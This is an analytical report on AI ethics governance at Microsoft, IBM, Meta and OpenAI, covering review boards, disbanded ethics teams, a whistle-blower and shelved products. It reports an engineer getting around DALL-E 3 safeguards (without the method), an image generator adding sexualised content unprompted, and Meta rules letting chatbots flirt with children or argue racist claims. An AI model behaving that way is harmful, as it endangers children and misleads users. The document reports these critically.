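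## Internal boards at Microsoft and IBM

Microsoft and IBM have their own employees review the ethics of their products, whereas Axon asked outsiders to do it. Microsoft and IBM can also make the review a condition of release.

### How Microsoft divides the work

Microsoft's oldest AI ethics body is the Aether committee, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, its president, founded it in 2016 to bring together the company's experts in technology, ethics, law and policy. The next year, one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, which would need a special review before release.

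In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, which took over those reviews. It also oversees the Responsible AI Standard, the rules that product teams must follow. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, runs the office as Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Aether now mainly advises on new and difficult problems, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website. For example, it organised studies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and the product teams had the results months before either was publicly available.

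Each product group has "responsible AI champions", who help colleagues apply the Standard day to day. A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice-presidents sits at the top and meets every quarter under Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's responsible AI leaders also regularly brief a committee of its board of directors.

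A champion probably knows the product best but works among the people who want to release it. The Office of Responsible AI is further removed from those people, but it depends on employees to tell it when a project needs a review.

### A police request for face recognition

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a real case that went through the review. A law enforcement agency wanted a face recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

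Microsoft currently requires a review if a project's foreseeable use or misuse could cause someone serious physical or psychological injury, affect their legal status or opportunities in life, or restrict their human rights. The older criteria were similar, and police face recognition clearly met them. An employee submitted all three uses through a central reporting tool. A champion then gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales staff and the customer. At this stage the champion also checks whether Microsoft has already ruled on something similar. All three uses then went to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group, which still heard the hardest cases at the time.

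The group refused to support using the technology in traffic stops, because it thought nobody could yet limit the harm from its mistakes. Misidentifying a driver could lead to a wrongful arrest, and Microsoft cites research showing that such errors are more likely for women and minorities. After Microsoft explained this, the agency dropped the idea. The group allowed a trial version for the prisons, on condition that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

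Splitting the request was sensible, because a prison can control the lighting and knows whom it is holding, which makes mistakes less likely than at a traffic stop. But prisoners can hardly refuse a scan, and Microsoft mentions no prisoners or defence lawyers among the people it consulted. Microsoft is also vague about what it turned down, describing the traffic stops first as identity checks and later as a search for "persons of interest". Axon's board had treated these as separate uses with different risks.

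The working group could pass cases it could not settle to the full Aether committee, which advised Microsoft's senior leadership team. Reviewers could stop an ordinary sale, but the senior leadership team made the final decision on new kinds of cases with a high impact.

### What the reviews have stopped or changed

Microsoft did more than 450 sensitive use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has handled since 2019. More than 30% involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence, and nearly 30% were for software made to order for a customer. Over the same year, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products. Some of these reviews may have been light, since employees answer a few factual questions about their product and a tool then selects the requirements it has to meet.

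These figures count reviews but not their results, so the total of 450 sensitive uses doesn't show how many Microsoft refused. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy some applications, and Horvitz's website says the reviews led Microsoft to turn down or limit some work for customers, but neither source gives a number.

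A few individual cases are public. In 2021 Reuters interviewed the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM about projects that panels of executives or other leaders had curbed. Claims Journal published the report as *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021). Microsoft's 2026 report describes reviews of two newer products.

| Project | What the company did | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Software that mimics voices | Microsoft restricted it | Company ethics chiefs, to Reuters |
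| An advanced face recognition system for a client | IBM rejected the request | Company ethics chiefs, to Reuters |
| Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks | Microsoft made it ask before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already agreed, and refuse to evaluate individual employees | Microsoft's 2026 report |
| Copilot Health, which answers health questions | Microsoft made it ask for missing details, such as how long symptoms have lasted, and opened it first to selected American adults | Microsoft's 2026 report |

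The evidence for all of these successes, and for the police case, is the company's own account. Anyone with access to Copilot Cowork can check that it asks before sending an email, but not whether its engineers would have added that step without a review. The rejected sales are even harder to check because the companies did not name the customers. The refusals may well have happened, since large companies turn down risky business for many reasons. But a company chooses which refusals to talk about, and is unlikely to disclose the cases where it ignored its reviewers.

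### The end of the Ethics and Society team

Until March 2023, Microsoft also had an Ethics and Society team. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Its closure became public because employees talked to the press, and Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes how it happened.

The Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, and the Ethics and Society team helped designers work out what the rules meant for a particular product. A former member said people read the office's principles and replied, "I don't know how this applies". The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined and discussed the harms their product might do. It also researched the harms of AI and advised product teams that had questions. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft no longer had a central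 team of ethicists for this work.

In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told them that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing staff hard to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting. One employee asked him to reconsider because the team was concerned about the harm Microsoft had done to society. Montgomery said he probably wouldn't, because the pressures remained the same, but promised that the team was "evolving" and not going away. Most of its members moved to other parts of the company. On 6 March 2023 he told the rest on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

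Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time, so the closure was not necessarily aimed at ethics work. The company replied that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for putting its AI principles into practice, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and that its overall investment in this work was still growing. In May 2023 Crampton announced more hiring, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023).

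The reply may be accurate without addressing the employees' concern. An ethicist who moves into a product team learns more about the product, but now works for a manager who has to meet a launch date. Scott also had conflicting roles, since he was one of the two leaders of the Responsible AI Council and, according to Montgomery, one of the two executives demanding speed. He was perhaps the person best placed to balance responsibility and speed, because he had the authority to order a delay. But employees who wanted a slower launch would have been appealing to an executive who was reportedly pushing for a faster one.

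In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's image model DALL-E. Tests had shown that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", produced pictures almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would show an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but it did not tell Platformer what they were.

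### Shane Jones and the image generator

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering lead, found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the model used by Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. He did not work on Copilot Designer and tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder (2024). Over the next three months he tried almost every internal channel for raising concerns. He described the results in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's directors.

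Jones first reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. On 14 December he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's directors to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted at once and would send its reasons later. Jones deleted it but says he never received the reasons. A company could reasonably want to fix a security flaw before anyone publicises it, though the letter did not explain how to exploit this one.

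As he kept testing, Jones found that Copilot Designer sometimes added a woman in her underwear even when he used no trick and typed only "car accident". OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that DALL-E 3 could produce suggestive images from innocent prompts, so both companies already knew of the risk. Jones reported several problems to the Office of Responsible AI, met senior managers responsible for the product, and wrote an internal post that received more than 70,000 views. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, or at least to warn users and change its Android age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

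His most useful evidence is about the office's email address for reporting concerns. Jones said that messages went to five employees and that senders got no tracking number or deadline for a reply. He also said a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people running it. If this is right, the product team could not act on a warning sent through the official channel. Jones contrasted this process with Microsoft's handling of cybersecurity reports, which he considered excellent.

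On 6 March 2024 he sent the letter to the directors and another to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Microsoft said it appreciated his efforts and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". This was a weak answer, because he had described in detail how those channels had failed him. Microsoft then blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, though The Decoder found that other problems remained, such as violent car crash scenes. The changes came within days of his letter to the FTC, after three months of internal complaints. Microsoft might have made them anyway, since it said it constantly adjusted its filters.

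Jones did not show that Copilot Designer was worse than every rival, and some of his demands were drastic. But Microsoft could have fixed much of what he found without withdrawing the tool. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT, which used the same OpenAI model, already had safeguards against many of the problems.

Microsoft has since reported improvements. It updated its whistle-blower policy in the year to mid-2026, partly to cover concerns about AI, but did not say in its short description of the change whether employees can now track a report. Its security response centre, the kind of system Jones had wanted to copy, received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft also looked for unrequested content when it tested its own image model, MAI-Image-1. The testers found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could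 produce pictures of children, and made the filters stricter even though this blocked some harmless images. Jones had reported a similar fault, but Microsoft says it found this one itself.

### IBM's AI Ethics Board

IBM formed its AI Ethics Board in 2019 and now calls it the Responsible Technology Board. The board also covers other new technologies, such as quantum computing. According to IBM, its co-chairs are Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi. Rossi co-wrote the 2021 article recommending chief AI ethics officers. In 2024, she shared the chair with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

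The board's members come from several professions. IBM's (2024) review of the board's first five years quotes IBM employees who worked on AI research, public policy, sustainability, social responsibility and workplace culture, and one who managed the company's data and AI software products. People affected by IBM's products can influence the board only indirectly at best, through employee groups formed around a shared background or interest, which help inform the board's positions.

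Each business unit has an "AI Ethics Focal Point", who looks for projects that may cause harm. The focal point can handle simple cases and sends harder ones to the board. The assessment covers what data the system uses, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for a harmful purpose. It ends with "guardrails", conditions on how the project may go ahead.

IBM says the board provides "governance and decision-making", which sounds stronger than advice, but the 2024 review does not explain whether the board can reject a project that the head of a business unit wants. The board answers to a Policy Advisory Committee of IBM's most senior leaders, and the review does not explain whether that committee can reverse the board's decisions. The review also gives no example of a refusal, even though IBM had told Reuters three years earlier about the rejected face recognition client.

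IBM's best-known refusal is its exit from general-purpose face recognition. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, chief executive Arvind Krishna told members of Congress that IBM no longer offered the technology. He wrote that the company opposed using it for mass surveillance, racial profiling and violations of human rights, according to Fortune (2020). IBM continued to support existing customers, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

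There is little reason to credit IBM's ethics board with the company's exit from facial recognition, which would have been an impressive result. A person familiar with the decision attributed it to more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates about accuracy and racial profiling, according to The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020). Part of that period came after *Gender Shades* tested IBM's own software. IBM did not mention the exit in its review of the board's achievements, though it had good reason to. The board may have advised Krishna privately, or he may have made the decision without it.

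Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". Engineers may take on more ambitious projects if they trust someone to catch their mistakes. The comparison would be more persuasive if IBM published more examples of the board slowing or stopping projects.

### What internal boards gain and lose

The greatest advantage of an internal board is that it can review products early. Aether's experts could study GPT-4 months before its release, while Axon's board heard about the school drones when it was almost too late to object. Internal reviewers can also ask for small changes, such as one more approval step in an office agent, that an outside panel meeting twice a year would never get to. However, Jones's experience suggests that a warning from inside the company may still not reach the right people.

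Reviewing products as part of the release process can be more useful than holding a formal veto if product teams expect the review and plan for it. A team that knows it must show how its AI agent resists hidden instructions will probably test for them early. But reviewers may come to see their job as getting products approved, and nobody outside the company would notice if they gradually became more lenient.

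Microsoft and IBM could fairly easily allow more public scrutiny of their reviews. They decide what the public learns about those reviews, whereas Axon's old board published its own reasoning, including its disagreements with the company. Both companies could publish, without naming customers, how many projects their reviewers approved, changed and refused, and how often executives overruled the reviewers. An outside auditor could check the figures against the records. Microsoft already counts its reviews by industry and type of technology, so counting their results should take little extra work.

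Protecting internal reviewers from reorganisation is harder. Outside bodies can disappear too, as Google's council did, but their members can explain in public what went wrong. The Microsoft employees who told Platformer about the end of the Ethics and Society team spoke anonymously. A company that wanted to keep its reviewers could forbid any large cut in their number unless its directors had heard from the reviewers and approved it. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders already brief a committee of directors regularly, the same one Jones wrote to.

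## Chief ethicists at Meta and OpenAI

A company can also make one senior specialist responsible for AI ethics. Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved rules allowing its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to the rules themselves. OpenAI's AI ethics lead left in July 2026 after less than a year, reportedly with no successor.

### Meta's chatbot rules

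In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (carried by Global News in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules let a bot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and, in one example, praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a bot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make up a damaging story about a living person if it added that the story was untrue.

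According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Reuters attributed the approval to the office and did not report what the ethicist had read, advised or objected to, so readers can't judge from its report how well the ethicist did the job.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters sent questions, removed the passages that let bots flirt or role-play romantically with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had pointed out and declined to provide the new version of the document.

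"Erroneous" is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the rules gave examples of both permitted and forbidden compliments to children, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line. The drafters may still have departed from company policy, as Stone said, in which case several departments let a serious mistake through. The other possibility is that the passages reflected what Meta wanted at the time and the approval process failed to prevent it. Reuters' reporting, as quoted by Common Dreams, supports this second explanation. Current and former employees said the document reflected Meta's "emphasis on boosting engagement with its chatbots". Two of them said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that claim.

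### What followed in Congress

The day after Reuters published its report, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. Hawley (2025) demanded every draft of the rules and records showing "who decided, when, why, who was notified" when Meta removed or revised any part of them. Senator Markey (2025) cited the chief ethicist's reported approval and asked how examples got into the document and who approved them. He had urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots.

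Senator Hawley extended his inquiry to other technology companies in September, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, reports in its post *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* that Zuckerberg declined to testify and Meta handed over some material.

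On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Civil-liberties groups consider its wording too broad (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). In August a Senate committee advanced four more proposals to protect children online, some covering chatbots. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In mid-November senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still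 see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

The GUARD Act, as Hawley's office summarises it, regulates what chatbots may do but leaves companies to decide who approves the rules their chatbots follow.

### Many approvals and no owner

Court documents released in January 2026 partly answer Hawley's question about who decided. New Mexico had sued Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms and obtained employees' messages from the months around the launch of Meta's AI companions in early 2024. In messages described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic companions that were under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block adults from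 creating them.

According to a colleague's message, Zuckerberg agreed with them on that point and also wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to the summary of a February 2024 meeting, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that generative AI managers had refused, calling it a "Mark decision".

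Zuckerberg wrote none of these documents, and Meta accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherry-picking" them. They do show that several senior people at Meta saw the danger more than a year before the public did, but those people lacked the authority to act on it.

Approval by several departments can hide this kind of disagreement. Lawyers usually ask whether a rule is legal, policy staff whether the company can defend it, and engineers whether they can train a chatbot to follow it. Each group can approve its part of a 200-page document in good faith and assume that someone else has dealt with the paragraph about children. The list of approvals then makes the document look more thoroughly checked than it was.

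Such a list also leaves out dissent. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, wrote in an email that he thought the company's approach to sexualised AI companions was unwise. A director who read only "approved by public policy" would not learn that. When a scandal breaks, each approver can blame the others, while the company calls the passage an error without naming who made it.

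Making one named person responsible for the whole document would not help much because it is so long. Someone would need to sign each of the most sensitive rules individually, including the sentence about romantic conversations with children.

In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. New Mexico later won $942 million in penalties and remediation, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The state's summary of the case covers recommendation systems, weak age checks and misleading safety claims but does not mention chatbots, so the judgment is not a verdict on Meta's chatbot rules.

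### The end of Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta had once employed more people to look for such problems. Its Responsible Innovation team, founded in 2018, had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts. Meta closed the team in September 2022 and said it would give most of its members other roles, according to Fortune (2022).

A separate Responsible AI team worked on reducing bias in Meta's models. It had been part of a central AI division. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, thought having a central division made it hard to turn research into marketable products. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes how Meta split up the division and moved the Responsible AI team to Social Impact, a department that built tools for non-profits. This put the team further from the company's main products, even though the reorganization brought other AI researchers closer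 to them.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most of its members joined the division building generative AI products, and the rest went to AI infrastructure, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta said the team's members would continue to support "responsible AI development and use".

The move put many of them where they could see problems early, since Meta released its AI companions only a few months later. But like the Microsoft ethicists who moved into product teams, they now worked for managers with products to launch, so any dispute would have started with an employee arguing with their own boss. The leader of a separate team can take a dispute to a more senior executive without first asking permission from the people they are criticising.

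Sinha and Davis worked on child safety, not in the Responsible AI team, and objected after that team was broken up. If the team had survived, it might have made the same objections and lost the same arguments, so the break-up alone is not enough to explain the chatbot rules.

### Bakalar at OpenAI

Chloé Bakalar, a political philosopher, joined Meta's Responsible AI team in May 2019, according to Health Evolution, and became the company's chief ethicist. Her work there, as described in her Princeton CITP profile, included identifying ethical problems in AI products and designing tools to help product teams deal with them. In August 2025 she moved to OpenAI as AI ethics lead. She left in July 2026 without a public announcement.

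The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* first reported Bakalar's departure in August. She had worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over whether machines could be conscious. A person familiar with her role said she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement. This claim comes from one anonymous source, but OpenAI's reply is consistent with it. A spokesperson said that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI", because several research teams deal with ethical questions as they build the models.

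Bakalar declined to comment, and her reasons for leaving are not public. Several people in charge of safety left at around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Achiam had previously led a seven-person team devoted to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, until the company disbanded it and moved its members elsewhere. Nothing on record connects Bakalar's departure to the others, though they may have had a common cause.

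### Everyone's job or somebody's

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for spreading ethics work across its staff. The people who train a model decide every day which data to use and which answers to reward, and a lone ethicist would never hear about most of these choices. When OpenAI reorganised its safety work to bring safety and research staff closer together, it similarly said that safety needed a more direct role in decisions about models and products (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

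Bakalar had similarly told an AI conference that ethics was "everyone's responsibility" and that no AI company should rely on a single employee as its "moral centre". But she was speaking as "someone whose job it is to lead this work". A company could address her concern about relying on one person by hiring a second ethicist, and it is harder to see how having none would help.

She had also described what shared responsibility requires in practice. In the abstract of her September 2025 Princeton University talk, *Doing Good Well*, she argued that ethics "cannot live merely in manifestos and memos" and must also appear in product plans, metrics and instructions for handling incidents. Someone has to choose those metrics, update them and speak up when they get worse.

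The main objection to OpenAI's approach is that when everyone shares a duty, there may be nobody who enforces it. Suppose a growing number of lonely users start to treat a chatbot as their partner. The team that trains the model finds that its replies follow the guidelines. The team responsible for the chatbot's memory knows that users like being remembered, and the team that measures usage is pleased that conversations are getting longer. Even if everyone involved cares about lonely people, no one might ask whether to delay the next release unless it is somebody's job to put these facts together.

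The same objection appears in an essay from the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company that also develops AI. In *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's giants don't need ethicists again"), 波波夫 (2026) argues that spreading responsibility eliminates dedicated oversight, but also describes ethics officers as having prestige without real power.

Companies usually combine shared responsibility with specialist oversight. They expect every employee to be honest with money, for example, and still hire auditors. OpenAI could reply that it already has safety specialists, and its spokesperson mentioned new systems to prevent models from misbehaving. But preventing misbehaviour means making a model follow its rules, and a Meta chatbot that flirted with a child could have been following its rules. Somebody also has to judge whether the rules are good. OpenAI consults outside advisers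 on users' well-being, but they are not there when its researchers decide which model behaviour to reward.

### The demand for philosophers

OpenAI parted with its ethicist while AI companies were hiring more philosophers. One philosophy graduate quoted by Semafor called the period "probably the best time to be a philosopher since Aristotle". Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) names four at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and several at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel.

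The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports six-figure salaries and a suspicion that companies are "ethics-washing". It also reports that Sam Altman claimed OpenAI had employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when designing ChatGPT's rules. That is hard to reconcile with having a single dedicated ethicist, unless OpenAI consulted most of them briefly and never hired them.

According to The Week, companies want philosophers to help shape how their models "think and behave". This work could prevent something like Meta's chatbot rules if the philosophers write the rules themselves, but it differs from an ethics officer's job. A philosopher may decide how a chatbot should answer a teenager who says she is in love with it, but have no say in whether the company offers the chatbot to teenagers. The number of philosophers a company employs is therefore a poor measure of how well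 it checks its own decisions.

### What a single officer would need

Meta's rules are a good test of what powers an ethics officer needs, because the worst ones were written down and anyone who read them could understand them.

The officer would first need access to the drafts, including the examples, while people were still arguing about them. Seeing the final document is too late if the important choices were made in a meeting eighteen months earlier. The officer should have been able to attend the February 2024 meeting, or at least read the summary and reply.

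An officer might also be allowed to delay any rule for ten working days, after which a named executive could overrule the objection in writing. This power need not be a permanent veto, or as binding as the Oversight Board's rulings on posts. A mistaken objection would do Meta very little harm. But to overrule an objection to a rule allowing romantic conversations with children, an executive would have to sign a statement that such conversations were acceptable, and many would reconsider.

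The officer would also need staff. The 200 pages covered child safety, race, medical advice, violence and sexual images of celebrities, and no one person is an expert in all of these. Even a well-qualified ethicist working alone would have to skim much of the document or trust the people who wrote it. A small team could divide it up and keep checking after the launch whether the chatbots followed the rules. Meta admits they did not always do so.

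Finally, the officer would need a way to reach the company's directors when the chief executive wants to go ahead. This is difficult at Meta because Zuckerberg also chairs the board. An officer who disagreed with a "Mark decision" would need to be able to meet directors who do not work for the company, without Zuckerberg in the room. Those directors might well have sided with him, but they would have known about the objections in 2024, two years before a court released them.

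## OpenAI's council on well-being and the erotic chatbot

OpenAI also took outside advice on how its products affect people. On 14 October 2025, nine months before its head of ethics left, it announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Hours later, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to adults. The council opposed the plan and OpenAI eventually shelved it, but by then employees and investors had also objected.

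### Eight advisers

By the time OpenAI created the council, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, had sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies might harm children and teenagers.

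Most of the council's members study how technology affects mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes six of the eight original members. David Bickham researches young people's use of social media, and Mathilde Cerioli studies how AI affects children's development. Munmun De Choudhury uses computational methods to study mental health online. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary designs digital games for mental health, David Mohr studies technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety, and Robert Ross is a former paediatrician who ran a health foundation. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the other two, Sara Johansen of Stanford University and Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist.

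None of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention, although more than forty experts had called for such expertise a month earlier, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI replied that it worked with a separate network of doctors, including specialists in crisis intervention, who help shape ChatGPT's behaviour and test its answers. These doctors provide some of the missing expertise, but like the philosophers at AI companies, they may have no say in whether a product launches.

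The council is an advisory body, and OpenAI said that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI asked the council to pose questions and "help define what healthy interactions with AI should look like". It planned regular check-ins and recurring meetings on how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. In its announcement, OpenAI did not promise to consult the council before launching a product, to publish the council's advice or to explain why it had rejected any. Unlike OpenAI, Axon had promised to consult its board early, so the members who resigned in protest in 2022 could point to a broken promise.

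Some members had already advised OpenAI informally, helping it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI had decided to build these controls and wanted help doing it well. The erotica plan raised the harder question of whether OpenAI should build the product at all.

### Altman's promise

Altman promised "erotica for verified adults" in December 2025, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*. He wrote that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He now thought the company could safely relax most of the restrictions, and said it was "not the elected moral police of the world".

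Much of this is reasonable. Adults can legally buy erotic novels, and few people would want a software company to stop them. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, can answer back, remember what the user said last week and seem pleased that the user has returned. A lonely user might come to prefer it to other people, so someone who has no objection to erotica could still object to Altman's plan.

Altman had not warned his staff about the post, and some were frustrated that it came so soon after the council's introduction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The council had held its first session the week before, and OpenAI's description of that session does not mention erotica. Whatever members knew beforehand, the announcement made their job harder, because instead of helping OpenAI decide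 whether to pursue the idea, they now had to persuade a chief executive to take back a public promise with a set date.

### The warning in January

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

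The Decoder says the members voted, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says only that their warning was unanimous. A vote would suggest a formal recommendation, which OpenAI would find harder to dismiss as a few worried remarks. OpenAI had already told the members it intended to go ahead despite their concerns, and it kept working on the feature.

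Some employees similarly feared that people would use the feature compulsively, ask for increasingly extreme material and neglect their real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, also opposed the plan. According to TechSpot, OpenAI dismissed her in January after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, and said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that she called the accusation "absolutely false". There is too little public evidence to say whether her opposition contributed to her dismissal.

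### How many minors could get through

OpenAI planned to keep minors out with software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. At one point this software mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives the number who could have reached the erotic chats:

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

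- The 12% error rate, which may come from a test, also holds for the minors who actually use ChatGPT. Later reports put it at about 10%, which would let 10 million through.
- The figure of 100 million is right. OpenAI can't know it exactly, because it has to estimate many users' ages.
- The software judges each user once. If it kept checking, it might catch some minors later, but it might also let through others it had previously stopped.
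- No second check stands in the way. Asking for an identity document would stop many of the minors whom the software missed.

The 12 million are also minors who could have opened an erotic chat, and many would never have tried. But the calculation leaves out any who borrowed an adult's account.

OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Both points may be true, but an error rate that is acceptable for a small website does far more damage at ChatGPT's size. If 10,000 minors visited a website each week, a 12% error rate would let in 1,200 of them. OpenAI would have had to cut its error rate to about 0.01% to let in as few as 10,000 minors a week.

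In February 2026 OpenAI said that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, so roughly 800 million were adults. If the software let all of those adults and 12 million minors access erotica, OpenAI could still truthfully advertise that 98.5% of the people with access were adults.

Making the software stricter would keep out more minors but also more adults. If it wrongly blocked 5% of adults, 40 million people would have to prove their age or lose access. A council of psychologists can't settle that trade-off with expertise alone, though it could tell OpenAI how much harm to expect if a 14-year-old gets in.

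### Why OpenAI shelved it

The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, but insisted the feature was still coming. Later that month it told the Financial Times it had put the plan on hold indefinitely.

OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". It also wanted to focus on tools for work, such as coding assistants, and drop "side quests", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. It closed its Sora video app the same week.

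People familiar with the matter also said that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content and found it hard to reverse this safely. They said that when engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Limiting the planned launch version to text had not solved the problem.

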